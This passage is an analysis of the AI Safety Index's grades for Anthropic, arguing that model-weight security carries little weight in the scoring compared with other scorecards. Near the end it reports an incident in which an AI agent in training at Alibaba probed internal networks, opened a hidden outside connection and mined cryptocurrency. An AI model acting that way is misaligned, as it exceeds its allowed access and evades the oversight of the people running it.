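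### Anthropic's grades since 2024

Anthropic has come first in all four editions. In December 2024 it got a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The table shows Anthropic's grades since then, from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 scorecard, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
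|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.64)** | **C+ (2.67)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

The overall score has moved by no more than 0.03 in a year, because gains in some domains offset losses in others. The Institute has also changed some of the indicators (the current harms domain had eight, then seven, then nine), so small differences between editions mean little. The safety frameworks grade, which rose by two steps, matters most here because that domain contains most of the Index's material on weight security.

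### How little security counts

The Future of Life Institute lists as a limitation of the Index that "we cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. The Index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. A company can test carefully whether its model helps people carry out cyberattacks and still leave the model itself easy to steal.

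The Institute's reason applies better to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic, which has published the share of its staff who work in security, a rough measure of investment. But a panel can't rank companies on a number that only one of them publishes, and staffing figures don't show whether the security work is good.

Weight security falls under the risk treatment indicator in the safety frameworks domain. This indicator covers continuous monitoring and three kinds of protection, which the Institute calls containment (controlling access to models), deployment safeguards (preventing misuse and accidents) and assurance (giving positive evidence that a model is safe).

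Containment could count for roughly 1.4% of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the domain's four indicators equally, risk treatment would make up a quarter of the domain's one-sixth share, or one twenty-fourth of the score. The 1.4% figure also assumes that containment is a third of risk treatment. AI Lab Watch gave its security category 12%.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had the same containment grade, and Anthropic then fell to an F while OpenAI rose to an A, those weights would reduce Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI by about 0.06 points (4.0 ÷ 72). The lead is now 0.38, so Anthropic would still be comfortably first.

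The true weight could be higher or lower, because each reviewer decides how much security counts. If every reviewer graded the safety frameworks domain on containment alone, security would determine a sixth of the overall score. A reviewer could also ignore security, because the Institute's scale for this domain covers thresholds, mitigations and governance in general and doesn't mention theft. The published comments suggest that most reviewers focused on other things. None of the seven reviewers' biographies describes a specialist in information security, and the Institute accepts that the panel can't cover every field.

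### What the reviewers read and said

The evidence on containment is limited. Anthropic's risk treatment sheet mostly restates version 3's plan to keep and extend the ASL-3 protections. It doesn't describe the controls or identify the attackers they should stop. A reviewer who relied on the sheet wouldn't learn that in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded from those attackers any employees with access to the weights.

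DeepMind's entry is more specific. It lists the RAND security level that DeepMind recommends for each dangerous capability:

| When a DeepMind model can | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Significantly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2 or somewhat above |
| Accelerate AI research | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 |

DeepMind says it is referring to RAND's goals and principles, not to the concrete measures RAND also describes, and the Future of Life Institute passes this qualification on to the panel. So DeepMind has named the attackers it has in mind but has not adopted RAND's measures for stopping them.

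OpenAI also does better than Anthropic on outside review. Its framework calls for regular outside audits of its security controls once a model reaches its "High" capability level. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. The Institute counts both commitments under governance rather than risk treatment.

The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+ and DeepMind a C. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling, and credited it with clear lines of responsibility and outside reviews. They praised DeepMind, which finished behind Anthropic, for its "sound RAND-based security-level mapping", the only remark about protecting weights in the Institute's summary of the reasons for these grades.

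The panel's main complaint about Anthropic was that it had dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel made similar complaints about OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Institute recommends that Anthropic restore the promise and use numerical thresholds, but it makes no recommendation to Anthropic about security.

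The rise from C to B- is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's weights are safer, or even that its security promises are stronger. During the same year, Anthropic gave up its promise to protect weights against state attackers. It also published more, including a second framework written for new laws in California and the European Union, and the panel's praise for detail fits this extra publishing better than it fits stronger security. The panel's membership also changed slightly.

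### Security in the other domains

Two indicators under existential safety touch on security. In the first, on company strategy, the Future of Life Institute asks for detailed plans to defend against terrorists and well-resourced states before critically dangerous systems exist. AI Lab Watch looked for something similar in its extreme security category. But the evidence the Institute supplied on Anthropic's strategy covers alignment research, loss of control and pausing. It includes nothing on defence against theft, not even the public security goals in Anthropic's roadmap. Anthropic's D+ in this domain, the same grade as OpenAI's, therefore can't be read as a judgement of its security plans.

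The second indicator covers how a company monitors its own AI systems. The sheet quotes Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs for suspicious behaviour, and notes that stricter internal controls appear only among Anthropic's recommendations to the industry. This is useful evidence about insiders, but the indicator is meant to measure how a company would catch a misaligned AI, so a reviewer could grade it without considering a dishonest engineer.

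Actual security breaches can count under current harms. In 2026 the Institute added an indicator covering major incidents and companies' responses to them, and two of its entries are ordinary security failures. DeepSeek left a database open to anyone on the internet, exposing more than a million records, including users' chats and the keys that programs use to log in. Hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

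In a third entry, the insider was an AI agent. While being trained at Alibaba, it began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this activity before the researchers did, and reviewers credited the company with handling the problem properly.

This indicator is one of nine in its domain, so with equal weights it makes up about 1.9% of the overall score. It depends on what becomes public, so a company loses no points for a theft it never notices or keeps quiet about.

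The survey's questions on external testing, internal use and safety practices don't cover how a company protects its weights, though such questions could have filled some of the gaps. The closest question is about which safeguards a company requires when many of its staff start using a new model, such as logging everything or limiting access to versions without safety training. The Chinese company Z.ai ticked four of the options. Anthropic replied that it takes a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product and the type of harm, which is too general for a reviewer to compare with other answers. OpenAI used a text box at the end to describe its security work, including payments to people who report flaws and grants for research on protecting AI systems.

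Some practices the Index rewards may make model weights a little harder to protect. Companies can earn credit for giving outside safety researchers deep access to models, up to the permissions an employee would have. This helps research but increases the number of people who could misuse their access. Anthropic reserves deeper access for a small number of testing partners. A reviewer might fairly lower its score for being unhelpful to researchers, while a security rater might prefer the restriction.

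### Whistleblowers and insider threats

The Index has no indicator for theft by employees, but three of its four governance indicators cover whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can safely use it. With equal weights, these three make up an eighth of the overall score, nine times the share calculated earlier for containment. Anthropic has the best governance grade, a B, and is one of two companies that have published a whistleblowing policy.

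A good whistleblowing policy protects someone who tells the board or a regulator that the company is breaking its rules. It doesn't stop anyone from stealing model weights, so Anthropic could earn top marks for its policy even if any of a hundred engineers could copy Claude's weights for a rival.

The risk treatment sheet mentions theft by insiders as background. In it, the Future of Life Institute summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories, among other things, to name the attackers they intend to stop and to protect against insider threats. The Institute tells reviewers that such rules are context and don't set the standard for a grade. If they did, reviewers would have found it hard to overlook Anthropic's exclusion of employees with access.

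### What the three scorecards share

Anthropic ranks first on all three scorecards, but this is weaker evidence than three independent ratings would be, because the Index borrows from the other two. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The Institute's reviewers did all the grading, so SaferAI influenced what they looked at but did not directly affect the marks.

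To assess existential safety, the Institute used the list of each company's safety research that Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch. The list ended in July 2025, and the Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The extended list has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Anthropic earned more than a third of its AI Lab Watch points for safety research, and the Institute names technical research as one reason Anthropic leads the Index, so the two raters are partly rewarding the same papers.

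All three raters also rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Anthropic described its practices too favourably, all three could overrate its security.

The Institute didn't use AI Lab Watch's security scores, and its panel often reached different conclusions from SaferAI. SaferAI scored Anthropic and OpenAI almost equally and Meta slightly above DeepMind, while the panel rated Anthropic's framework a step above OpenAI's and DeepMind's above Meta's. Timing may explain some of the difference, since SaferAI's 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The Institute gives July 2026 as the date of SaferAI's latest update, so SaferAI may since have scored a newer version.

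### Evidence outside the grades

SaferAI restricts itself to safety frameworks, but the Institute can use any public document. It could therefore have given the panel Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 controls and the section on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The safety frameworks sheet explains at length what Risk Reports must contain and how Anthropic may redact them, but uses nothing from that section. The August report, which also has a section on the weights, came too late for the panel.

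Anthropic writes these reports itself, but its policy requires an external review only if a report is both heavily redacted and about a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic has to remove for legal reasons, and should assess both the analysis and the redactions. Someone with that access could judge the section on weights far better than any of the three raters.
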